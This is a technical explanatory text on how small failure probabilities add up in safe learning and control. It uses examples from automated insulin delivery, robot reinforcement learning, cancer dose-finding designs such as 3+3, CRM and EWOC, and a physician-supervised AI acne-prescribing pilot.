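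Hutchinson and colleagues use this link to turn the safety constraint into a limit on variance. Since they assume normally distributed disturbances with a known covariance, they can use the exact margin of 2.33 standard deviations for δ = 1%. They suggest using Cantelli's inequality to extend the method to other kinds of disturbance.

They also assume that doing nothing keeps the system stable and meets the constraint with a margin. If it doesn't, the designer can supply a simple controller that does. The algorithm begins with small random inputs to learn how the system responds. It then finds the best plan its data allow and blends it with the safe controller until even a pessimistic estimate of the variance meets the limit. It moves towards each new plan gradually, so the actual variance stays close to the planned variance while the system adjusts.

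Hutchinson and colleagues prove that this algorithm meets the constraint at every step, including during the learning phase. Its regret grows roughly as √T once T is large enough. Earlier methods for systems with several dimensions achieved regret of order T^(2/3) under a stricter requirement that the limit hold for every disturbance within a known range. No controller can meet that requirement if disturbances follow a normal distribution, because they can then be arbitrarily large.

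As in the work on dosing, the regret compares the learner with the best controller that obeys the same constraint, here the best stable linear one. But a single δ covers both random disturbances and estimation error. The proof reserves a tiny part of it, δ/(6T), for estimation error and leaves the rest for disturbances.

The paper has no experiments, and its constants are far from practical. With the settings in the proof, the initial phase of random inputs lasts more than 90,000 steps even for the simplest system. A shorter phase might well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover it.

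Hutchinson and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker at a given moment than the formula may suggest, because it limits a probability averaged over all the ways earlier disturbances could have turned out. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the risk to the next patient given everything the learner has observed.

If the car in the example has already drifted 55 cm from the centre, its expected position after the next correction is 44 cm, and the chance that a new disturbance carries it past 60 cm is about 14%. The constraint allows this because the car is rarely so close to the edge. A linear controller can't reduce the risk only at such moments, because it corrects the same share of the deviation wherever the car is.

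## How small failure probabilities add up

A 1% risk of exceeding the threshold may be acceptable for a patient who receives a single dose. For a car that corrects its steering ten times a second, the same risk per decision would mean a failure about every ten seconds. Whether a limit on each decision is low enough therefore depends on how many decisions there will be.

Suppose a learner makes T decisions, and each fails with probability δ, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability (1 − δ)^T, so the probability of at least one failure is

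1 − (1 − δ)^T.

If the failures may depend on one another, the union bound still holds:

P(at least one failure) ≤ δ + δ + … + δ = Tδ.

The sum can't be too small, because it counts a run with one failure once and a run with several failures several times.

| Example | δ | Decisions | Chance of a failure if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with one dose per patient | 1% | 45 | 36% | 45% |
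| Insulin every five minutes, one day | 0.1% | 288 | 25% | 29% |
| Insulin every five minutes, one week | 0.1% | 2,016 | 87% | 100% |
| Driving, ten decisions a second, one hour | one in a million | 36,000 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Driving, ten decisions a second, 20 hours | one in a million | 720,000 | 51% | 72% |

The wording of the constraint determines which formula a designer may use. If the estimates are correct, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule keeps each decision's risk at or below δ regardless of what happened before, so the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, even if the decisions aren't independent. Hutchinson and colleagues' rule limits the risk averaged over earlier disturbances, so the designer can use only the union bound, nδ.

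### Wrong estimates and bad luck

The probability δ′ that the learner's estimates are wrong need not grow with the number of decisions. A drug's mean harm is a fixed quantity, so a designer can make the confidence intervals wide enough to contain it in every round. Slivkins's textbook therefore uses a strict standard for each interval. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, there are at most 3,000 intervals, and each is wrong with probability at most 2/1,000⁴. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most six in a billion. This standard requires wider intervals because it puts a factor of ln T in the confidence radius, but ln T grows very slowly with the number of rounds, T.

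Outcome noise is different because each decision brings a new draw. The chance of at least one failure in T decisions is therefore at most

δ′ + Tδ.

If both probabilities are 1%, the limit rises from 2% for one patient to 46% for a trial of 45.

### A dose every five minutes

In automated insulin delivery, a machine makes a very large number of dosing decisions for one person. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning users still request insulin for their meals. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which in severe cases leads to unconsciousness and can kill. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

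One such system, Control-IQ, sets the dose every five minutes, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. That makes 288 decisions a day and 105,120 a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of doing harm, a user would average about 105 failures a year. To keep the risk of any failure in a year below 1%, the union bound requires a per-decision limit δ of about one in 10.5 million.

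In practice, these systems follow rules that limit each dose. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes how Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. The system reduces background insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it if the prediction is below 70. If the prediction is above 180, the system calculates the extra dose that would bring glucose down to 110 and gives only 60% of it, at most once an hour. When the sensor signal has been missing for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the user's preset rates.

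The controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* also allows for insulin that has built up from earlier doses:

largest dose = insulin needed to reach the target − insulin still active + usual background dose.

Suppose glucose is 200, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 45, so the user needs 2 units. If 1.5 units are still active, the controller can add at most 0.5 to the background dose, and if more than 2 are active, it can add nothing.

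*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes controllers that learn from recorded data and can deliver at most 90 milliunits of insulin a minute, whatever the patient's weight. This cap is the highest rate in the records of six patients. It allows only 0.45 units in five minutes, but a pump running at this rate all day would deliver almost 130 units, far more than most adults with type 1 diabetes need.

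### Average time at low glucose

Clinical targets limit the share of time a person spends at low glucose to less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. These limits apply to an average over time, and they don't set a probability limit for each dose. Four per cent of a day is 58 minutes, but a single six-hour low is only 3.6% of a week. A week with such a low therefore meets both targets if glucose is below 54 for less than about 1.7 of those hours.

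Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, analysed data from 8,604 users of CamAPS FX, an adaptive system that adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. At glucose settings near the default, the median user spent 2.2% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL and 0.33% below 54 mg/dL. Crossing either threshold was fairly common, but severe hypoglycaemia was very rare, with 11 reports over more than 500,000 days, or about 0.8 per 100 patient-years.

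Seven of the 11 events appeared to result from excessive doses that users had requested manually. The system makes 60 to 90 million adjustments in 500,000 days, so the other four events amount to one per 15 to 22 million adjustments. The true rate may be higher, since safety reports can miss events and the analysis excluded people with less than eight weeks of use.

*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher rate among 13,922 people aged 2 to 20. The study compared users of automated systems with users of a sensor and a pump that did not adjust doses automatically.

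| Outcome | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 64% | 52% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Hypoglycaemic coma per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

At 288 dosing decisions a day, 5.59 severe hypoglycaemia events per 100 patient-years is about one per 1.9 million decisions. Average glucose control was clearly better with automated insulin dosing and comas were rarer, but the difference in severe hypoglycaemia could be due to chance. Ketoacidosis was more common with automation. Because it comes from too little insulin, withholding doses isn't enough to make a controller safe.

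Evidence on newer learning-based controllers comes mostly from simulations and small trials. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial in which people used both a neural-network controller and an established one. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the neural-network controller and 1.8% with the established one. A pilot trial is too small to compare the rates of severe events.

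In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a learning-based controller on ten virtual patients. On average, the patients spent 3.8% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, which meets the clinical target, but the worst-affected fifth spent 11.0%. This rose to 37.4% when 5% of sensor readings were missing at random. A separate safety layer limited each dose and its change from the previous dose, with the same limits for every patient. In the run that Zhang and colleagues examined, this layer altered every dose the planner proposed. They stress that keeping each dose within its limits does not guarantee a safe glucose level afterwards.

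### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A designer who cares about a whole day or journey can limit its risk directly. Let ε be the tolerated probability of at least one failure in a run of T decisions. The whole-run constraint requires that

P(cost₁ ≤ τ and cost₂ ≤ τ and … and cost_T ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ε.

In control engineering, a joint chance constraint requires a system to remain safe across all steps with at least a given probability. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) define safety this way in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* and point out that it is stricter than requiring the same probability at each step separately.

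Wachi and colleagues describe the constraint as hard to solve directly, and most researchers approximate it. Standard algorithms work with costs that add up from step to step, but whether a run contains any failure is not a sum. The number of failures, N, is a sum, so researchers limit its expected value instead, using the fact that

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

It is therefore enough to keep the expected number of failures at or below ε. The simplest way is to allow each step a failure probability of ε/T. A designer can also divide ε unevenly, giving a larger share to a lane change than to a stretch of empty road.

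Paternain and colleagues show that the average failure probability per step must be at most ε/T for this argument to work. Limiting the average to ε is too weak, because a policy can fail exactly once in every 100-step run and still have an average failure rate of 1% per step.

For tasks without a fixed end, the method uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives each step slightly less weight than the one before. The guarantee then holds only up to a chosen step, because later failures carry very little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a guarantee for about 100 steps requires a tolerance of ε/273, and one for 1,000 steps requires about ε/2.3 million.

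The reward lost by dividing a failure tolerance among many decisions depends on what the learner knows about the noise. In the earlier dosing example, the sub-Gaussian rule allowed a dose of 0.40 at a 1% tolerance. If the designer divides that 1% among the 105,120 decisions of a year, the rule still allows 0.26. If the learner knows only the mean and standard deviation of the noise, the same division reduces the permitted dose from 0.17 to 0.0006, which is practically no treatment.

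### A whole-run guarantee for robots

In November 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* applied this approach to a humanoid robot and a small drone. The humanoid's controller acts 50 times a second, so a ten-second episode has 500 steps. Suppose the designer allows at most 1% of episodes to contain an unsafe step. The method adds 1 − 0.01/500 = 0.99998 to a total for each unsafe step, subtracts 0.00002 for each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero.

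An episode with no unsafe steps has a cumulative cost of −0.01, and an episode with one unsafe step has a cumulative cost of 0.99. The expected cost is zero if one episode in 100 has a single unsafe step and the rest have none. More generally, the expected cost is E[N] − 0.01, where N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Keeping it at or below zero therefore limits E[N] to 0.01, which also limits the probability of any unsafe step in the episode to 1%. A limit on cumulative cost can thus guarantee a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run if the designer sets the costs this way.

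The condition is sufficient but can be much too strict. If a robot that falls stays in an unsafe position for 100 steps, the cumulative constraint allows a fall in only one episode in 10,000, although the designer would accept one in 100.

Discounting, by contrast, weakens the guarantee. By the paper's formula, a discount factor of 0.999 loosens the 1% limit to 1.3% over 500 steps, and a factor of 0.99 loosens it to 30%. The designer can restore the original limit by tightening the constraint. In the experiments, the researchers used discounting and a smoothed version of the cost because these worked better. The direct yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning, perhaps because it gives the algorithm so little information.

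They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the quantity that a whole-run constraint limits. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer of these episodes than a standard algorithm trained on the same reward, and it eventually earned a similar reward. On a squatting task, a standard algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty weight, and the suitable weight varied greatly from task to task. The drone also avoided moving obstacles in a real arena.

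Failure probabilities also add up in the paper's guarantee for the training process. Before every update, the algorithm runs the current policy many times to estimate its safety, and any of these estimates can be wrong. If each update has a failure probability of δ′, the guarantee over K updates holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ′. To limit the total failure probability to 1% over 1,000 updates, δ′ must be 0.001%. Lowering δ′ from 1% to 0.001% only about doubles the number of runs the theorem requires per update, because that number depends on the logarithm of 1/δ′.

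Even when the estimates are good enough, the theorem allows a violation that depends on their remaining error and bias. The experiments also used fewer runs and larger update steps than the theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee the low violation rates they found.

### Failures that come together

The union bound holds under any kind of dependence, but it doesn't show how failures are distributed across days. If each of 288 daily decisions has a failure probability of δ = 0.1%, the expected number of failures is 0.288 a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, about one day in four has a failure, usually just one. At the other extreme, a shared cause makes all 288 decisions fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days.

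Insulin dosing lies between these extremes. If the sensor reports every five minutes, a user who spends 0.33% of the time below 54 mg/dL has about one such reading a day. If the readings were independent, 61% of days would have at least one. But glucose takes time to recover, so low readings cluster. If each low lasts 20 minutes, it produces four readings, and lows occur about once every four days. Clustering makes lows less frequent but longer, and longer lows may be more dangerous.

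One wrong dose can also lead to another. If a user eats before exercise to avoid low blood glucose, an automated system may respond to the rising glucose with extra insulin, which then causes low blood glucose during the exercise. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* warns that this can become a cycle and recommends a mode that blocks automatic correction doses.

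Other errors persist because the model is wrong about a particular person. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adolescents were about twice as sensitive to insulin as the patients with stable glucose, yet all had the same dose limits. A limit that is too high for one patient will still be too high five minutes later. A wrong estimate can also affect many patients at once, as in the earlier example of a trial that raised the dose for nine patients at a time.

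Cars that run the same software share its errors. Imagine 950 cars, the number in Cruise's recall, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one car will fail that day. If they all come from one faulty map update, there is a 0.1% chance that all 950 cars will fail. The expected number of failures is 0.95 in both cases, but 950 failures in one day could overwhelm a city's emergency services.

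Every car in Cruise's fleet had the pull-over fault, but only a rare kind of collision could trigger it. Such a fault is likely to injure people one at a time, and it remains in every car until the company changes the software.

### What a record without failures proves

To check a small δ by testing, one needs many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is

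(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If each trial independently has a small probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For a 1% yearly risk from automated insulin delivery, the rule of three requires 300 patient-years without a failure. Counting decisions gives the same answer. At 288 decisions a day, the risk per decision is one in 10.5 million, and 3 divided by that is about 31.5 million decisions, or 300 years. Most trials are much smaller. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* assigned 129 people to automated delivery for six months, or about 65 patient-years, so its rate of 1.82 severe events per 100 patient-years corresponds to roughly one event.

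A few failures leave even more uncertainty about the true risk than none. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* includes a trial in which 3 of 112 young people using an automated system had severe hypoglycaemia, as did 1 of 53 receiving standard care. These results are compatible with a true risk of up to about 7% with the automated system and 9% with standard care, so they can't show which is safer.

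The rule also requires independent trials. At ten decisions a second, a car makes three million decisions in about 83 hours, which would be enough to confirm a δ of one in a million only if the decisions were independent. Successive decisions on an empty motorway are nearly identical and provide no evidence about a pedestrian under the car. Likewise, a year of safe dosing in one patient gives 105,120 decisions but only one test of whether the model suits a new patient. For that question, n has to be the number of patients.

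A system that keeps learning changes during testing. If it adopts a new policy after a million decisions without a failure, those decisions support the new policy only in situations where the old one would have acted the same way.

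## Limits on overdosing in clinical trials and AI prescribing

An insulin pump doses the same person thousands of times, so the risk of each dose has to be tiny. Researchers accept far more risk in early cancer trials, where they usually look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which the risk of a serious toxic reaction equals a target of about a fifth to a third.

Before such a trial, doctors list the reactions that count as serious, which they call dose-limiting toxicities. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin whose list covered severe side effects but left out nausea, vomiting and any fever that doctors could quickly control. Doctors usually watch for dose-limiting toxicities during the first cycle of treatment and record only whether a patient had one, so the expected cost of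 a dose is the probability of such a reaction.

Trials set the target this high because doctors expect larger doses of conventional chemotherapy to work better, and because most participants have run out of other treatments. The chance of benefit is still modest. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 460 early cancer trials in which 10.6% of patients responded to treatment.

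### The 3+3 rule

The most common way to search for the MTD is the 3+3 rule, which needs no statistical model. Doctors give a dose to three patients and count the toxic reactions:

- If there are none, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
- If there is one, three more patients get the same dose. The doctors go up only if none of these three has a reaction.
- If there are two or more, among three patients or six, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the MTD.

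Burnett and colleagues describe a stomach cancer trial that tested rising doses of the drug 5-fluorouracil. One patient had a toxic reaction at 500 mg per square metre of body surface a day, but three more patients at that dose had none. At 750 mg, two patients had reactions, so the doctors stopped and recommended 500 mg.

If p is the true probability of a toxic reaction and q = 1 − p, the chance that the doctors move up from a dose is

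q³ + 3pq⁵.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a reaction, and the second is the chance that one of them does and none of the next three do. The rule moves past the dose 71% of the time when p is 20%, 43% when p is a third, and 17% when p is 50%, meaning that the dose harms half of all patients.

The 3+3 design also has no explicit target toxicity rate and does not use results from other doses. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which about half of the patients in 3+3 trials received less than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

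### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses every result so far to fit a curve that links dose to risk. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

One common version starts with a guessed risk for each dose and raises all the guesses to the same power, which it estimates from the data. Suppose the guesses for three doses are 11%, 20% and 31%, and the target risk is 20%. The trial begins with the middle dose. If patients have more reactions than expected, the power might fall from 1 to 0.7, which changes the estimates to 21%, 32% and 44%. The next patient gets the lowest of the three doses, even if nobody has taken it yet.

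The rViscumin trial used this method with a target of 20%. Doctors began at 10 nanograms per kilogram and raised the dose one patient at a time until the eleventh patient, at 4,000 nanograms, had a toxic reaction. From then on, the model recommended the doses. During the trial, the doctors decided that this first reaction was not dose-limiting, so they corrected the record and ran the model again. After 37 patients, they chose 5,600 nanograms, which had an estimated risk of 16%, compared with 31% for the next dose up. Without the correction, they would have chosen a lower dose.

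In its basic form, the method makes no distinction between overshooting the target risk and undershooting it by the same amount. With a target of 20%, an estimated risk of 25% counts the same as one of 15%.

### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks published a more cautious rule in 1998, called escalation with overdose control (EWOC). Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, set it out in detail. The next patient gets the highest dose x for which

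P(MTD < x, given all results so far) ≤ α.

The bound α is often 25%, which is the best choice for a doctor who considers an overdose of 1 mg three times as bad as an underdose of 1 mg. In general, a bound of α is best for a doctor who considers the overdose (1 − α)/α times as bad.

To calculate the probability, Babb and colleagues assumed that the risk rises with the dose along an S-shaped logistic curve,

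risk at dose x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x))), with β₁ > 0.

The MTD and the risk at the lowest dose, both of which doctors can interpret, determine the curve. The method starts by treating every MTD in the planned range as equally likely, and every risk at the lowest dose between zero and the target as equally likely. It updates these probabilities after each result.

The first patient gets the lowest dose, and the doctors suspend or end the trial if they have a toxic reaction. If the patient has no toxic reaction, the result gives information about the risk at the lowest dose but none about the MTD. The second patient's dose is therefore a quarter of the way up the range when α is 25%. In a trial with doses from 140 to 425 mg, the dose would rise from 140 to 211 mg after a single patient. Wheeler and colleagues note that some clinicians may find this too fast.

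In a simplified example of an update, the target is one third and the MTD is 100, 200, 300 or 400 mg, each with a probability of 25%. The highest dose the rule permits is 200 mg, because the probability that the MTD is lower is exactly 25%. Three patients take 200 mg and none has a toxic reaction.

| Possible MTD | Probability before | Risk at 200 mg | Chance of no reaction in three patients | Probability after |
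|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 25% | 60% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 200 mg | 25% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 16.2% |
| 300 mg | 25% | 15% | 61.4% | 33.5% |
| 400 mg | 25% | 5% | 85.7% | 46.8% |

The doctors get the last column by multiplying each earlier probability by the chance of the result and rescaling the products to add up to 100%. The probability that the MTD is below 300 mg is now 3.5% + 16.2% = 19.7%, so the next patient can have 300 mg. A dose of 400 mg is still too high, because the probability that the MTD is below it is 53.2%.

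If one of the three patients had had a reaction, the probability that the MTD is only 100 mg would have been 24%, and the trial would have stayed at 200 mg. If two had, that probability would have been 60%, and the next patient would have received 100 mg.

### What the 25% bound does not cover

The patient who now takes 300 mg has a 19.7% chance of getting more than the MTD, but a higher chance of a toxic reaction. Suppose the risk at 300 mg is 80% if the MTD is 100 mg, 60% if it is 200 mg, a third if it is 300 mg and 15% if it is 400 mg. Weighted by the probabilities in the last column, the patient's risk is

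0.035 × 80% + 0.162 × 60% + 0.335 × 33.3% + 0.468 × 15% ≈ 31%.

More data would not make this patient safe. If the doctors learned that the MTD was exactly 300 mg, the probability that a 300 mg dose is an overdose would fall to zero, but the risk of a toxic reaction at that dose would rise to 33%.

EWOC therefore places an expected-cost constraint on each decision. The threshold τ is the target toxicity, here one third, and α corresponds to δ′, the probability that the estimates are wrong. A patient's risk could in principle be as high as 50% even when the bound is met, because 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%.

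Burnett and colleagues describe a real trial of this kind, which tested the cancer drug ceritinib in 19 patients. The doctors could use the largest dose with less than a 25% probability that its risk of toxicity was above 33%. They chose 750 mg, for which this probability was 7.3%. That figure is not a patient's risk of toxicity at that dose. One of the six patients who took 750 mg had a dose-limiting toxicity.

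### From each decision to an average

A limit on every decision also limits an average. Let O be 1 for a patient who gets more than the MTD and 0 for anyone else. Under EWOC, the expected value of O is at most α for each patient, given the results up to then, so in a trial of n patients

E[(O₁ + O₂ + … + O_n) / n] ≤ α.

Rogatko and colleagues, one of whom co-invented the method, call this limit on the expected share of overdosed patients the method's defining property. Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues (2020) describe α the same way in *GUIP1*.

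This average is over possible drugs as well as patients. When the doctors in the example first used 200 mg, there was a 25% chance that the MTD was 100 mg. In that case all three patients received too much; otherwise none did. The expected share of overdosed patients was therefore 25%, although the actual share was either 0% or 100%. If a drug turns out to be much more toxic than the doctors assumed, the share of overdosed patients can be far above α without breaking the guarantee.

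### How the designs compare in simulations

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated trials with a target of 20%, using three curves that differ in how steeply the risk rises around the MTD.

| Risk one dose below, at and one dose above the MTD | Correct dose chosen (3+3 / CRM / EWOC) | Patients overdosed (3+3 / CRM / EWOC) |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 20%, 71% | 68% / 76% / 70% | 18% / 9% / 12% |
| 6%, 20%, 42% | 49% / 74% / 57% | 23% / 15% / 30% |
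| 9%, 20%, 34% | 37% / 54% / 40% | 24% / 16% / 36% |

EWOC overdosed more patients than the CRM on all three curves, and more than the 3+3 rule on two. Burnett and colleagues, by contrast, state that EWOC exposes fewer patients to possible overdoses than the CRM. The settings may explain part of the conflict, because the CRM in these simulations was also cautious, typically choosing a dose with an estimated risk just below the target. The overdoses also differ in severity. A dose one step too high carries a risk of 34% instead of 20% on the third curve, and 71% on the first.

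EWOC looks more cautious in Wheeler and colleagues' simulations, which compared a fixed bound of 25% with bounds that rise during the trial. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients in each of ten scenarios. The fixed bound led to the fewest toxic reactions on average. But in trials with six set doses, it gave the fewest patients the MTD in eight of the ten scenarios.

For this reason, some trials have raised the bound as results came in. One scheme starts at 10% and reaches 50% by the 21st of 40 patients. If the dose can take any value, the expected share of overdosed patients from the second patient on is the average of their bounds, about 40%. The low starting bound therefore mainly protects patients treated early, when the doctors know least.

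A rising bound can also lead the model to recommend a higher dose right after a patient has a toxic reaction. This was rare in the simulations, but Wheeler and colleagues consider it a serious ethical problem. Their version prevents it by raising the bound only when the previous patient had no toxic reaction.

In June 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a protocol that used EWOC, although it had approved other protocols that did. Among other conditions, the agency wanted at least three patients on each dose once anyone had a moderate side effect, and no dose increase after a third of the patients on a dose had toxic reactions, "even if the model recommends it". The researchers had to use accelerated titration instead, which tests one patient per dose until the first moderate side effect and then follows a version of the 3+3 rule.

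Rogatko and colleagues responded with simulations in which EWOC gave more patients a dose within 15% of the MTD. In some accelerated trials, nearly half of the patients had toxic reactions. But those trials began at the true MTD, while the EWOC trials began at the bottom of the dose range, so the safety comparison was uneven.

Few trials have used EWOC. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review that found it in 3 of 1,235 early cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006, and a later count of 17 trials between 2001 and 2013.

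### Three designs from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have proposed designs with explicit safety guarantees, but the guarantees apply to different things.

SEEDA, the design by Shen and colleagues that first gives every dose once, tries to help as many patients as possible while meeting

P(average toxicity over all n patients ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the toxicity limit. The average runs over the patients in a trial, and the probability runs over trials. Their theorem allows a small excess over θ.

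In one simulation, the limit on the risk of toxicity was 35%, and the six doses had risks of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. SEEDA recommended one of the two best permitted doses in 94.6% of trials. It gave about 17% of patients one of the two doses above the limit, but the average risk across all patients was only about 20% because many others received much safer doses. Each simulated trial had 900 patients, whereas most real early trials have fewer than 100.

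The CRM gave 63% of patients one of the two highest doses in the same simulation. It aims for the dose whose risk is closest to 35%, and 45% is closer than 20%.

SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation) is also less cautious than its name suggests. When it decides which doses are acceptable, it optimistically lowers its toxicity estimates to allow for error. Shen and colleagues prove that it rarely excludes a safe dose, but that it reliably excludes unsafe ones only after treating enough patients.

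*SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) searches for the maximum tolerated dose of two drugs given together. It requires that, in at least 95% of trials, the share of patients with toxic reactions stays at or below 35%, which is a target of 30% plus a margin of 5 points.

The method keeps a running balance, much like the one in conservative bandits. Each patient adds 0.35 to it, and the algorithm subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the risk that patient faced. Suppose ten patients have received combinations with an estimated risk of 25%. With the eleventh patient's allowance, the balance is

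11 × 0.35 − 10 × 0.25 = 1.35.

No risk can exceed 1, so the safety check would now allow any combination. The algorithm still picks the one most likely to be the MTD, but it can expose the eleventh patient to more risk because the earlier patients were treated safely.

Lee and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials of 60 patients for each of five sets of toxicity risks. Between 0.1% and 4.0% of trials broke the limit with the safety check, compared with between 2% and 46% without it.

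In another simulation, 80 patients came from two groups, one of which tolerated the drugs less well. When the algorithm treated everyone as a single population, only 0.4% of trials broke the overall limit, but the more sensitive group exceeded it in 73% of trials. A version that modelled the groups separately and chose which group to recruit from reduced that 73% to 4.9%.

SAFE-T comes closest to a constraint on each decision. In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (2024), Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues aim to keep the risk of toxicity below the limit for every dose in the trial, with a probability of about 1 − δ. They say SEEDA's first step, trying every dose in turn, "cannot be used in practice".

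SAFE-T starts with the lowest dose and can go only one step above the highest dose it has already tried in the patient's group. δ covers the whole trial, so SAFE-T divides it among the decisions. If the first three of 51 patients get the lowest dose, 48 decisions remain. With a δ of 5%, each decision can use about 0.1%, so the estimated risk has to stay below the limit even after the algorithm adds a margin of 3.1 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, EWOC's 25% corresponds to a margin of 0.7 standard deviations.

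Chien and colleagues tested SAFE-T in 18 invented scenarios with two groups of patients. In 16 of them, it gave unsafe doses less often than, or about as often as, the 3+3 rule, the CRM and an earlier learning-based design. In another test, where it could choose any dose within a range, the share of patients who received an unsafe dose varied from zero to 26%, depending on the scenario and the group. SAFE-T's guarantee assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the statistical model it starts with, but the test curves did not.

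| Design | What has to stay within the limit | What the probability applies to | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWOC | The next patient's dose | One decision, given the results so far | Real trials and simulations |
| SEEDA | Average toxicity over all patients | A whole trial | Simulations |
| SDF-Bayes | Share of patients with toxic reactions | A whole trial | Simulations |
| SAFE-T | Toxic risk of every dose used | A whole trial | Simulations |

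Shen, Lee and their colleagues used some real trial data, but only to build simulations. None of the four designs limits an individual's risk of a toxic reaction to anywhere near 1%. SAFE-T could if the designer set the toxicity limit that low, but finding an MTD requires a limit of 20% or more.

### One volunteer first

Healthy volunteers have no tumour for a drug to treat, so they have little reason to accept such risks. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) calls trials that search for an MTD in healthy volunteers inappropriate. The guideline took effect in February 2018, two years after the death in the BIA 10-2474 trial.

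The best-known precaution is sentinel dosing. In each new group, one person receives the drug first, and the staff wait and review the results before they treat the others. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive it at the same time. The length of the wait depends on how quickly the drug acts and how much doctors know about it.

Sentinel dosing would have protected five of the six men who received TGN1412 if the wait after the first dose had been long enough, but it does not reduce the first volunteer's risk. The precaution works even when nobody can quantify the probability of harm, as often happens with a new type of drug.

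Under the guideline, the staff should also review each group's results before the next group gets a higher dose, and look again at earlier groups because some harm appears late. For example, if a protocol requires 48 hours of safety data, a reaction on the seventh day would come too late for the first decision but could still affect the next one.

For healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less serious reactions in two people in the same group. By contrast, a cancer trial using the 3+3 rule can move to a higher dose after one toxic reaction in six patients.

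Another rule limits the amount of drug in the body. The agency wants staff to compare this limit with the highest level in any individual, not with the group's mean. If the limit is 100 and three volunteers have peak levels of 40, 50 and 120, the mean is only 70, but the third volunteer's level is enough to stop the trial.

### An AI that writes new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

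In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician can still find every error, but possibly after the patient has begun treatment. If none of the 500 decisions contains a serious error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 0.6%, provided later patients resemble the first 500.

Checking a sample of prescriptions monitors the AI's average error rate. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 1% of prescriptions and the physician checks 20 a week. The physician has about an 18% chance of finding at least one error in a given week, so would probably find one within a couple of months. A patient outside the sample gets no such check. The AI's short list of permitted treatments, all applied to the skin, protects that patient by limiting how much harm a wrong choice can do.

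## Crash rates and limits on each manoeuvre in automated driving

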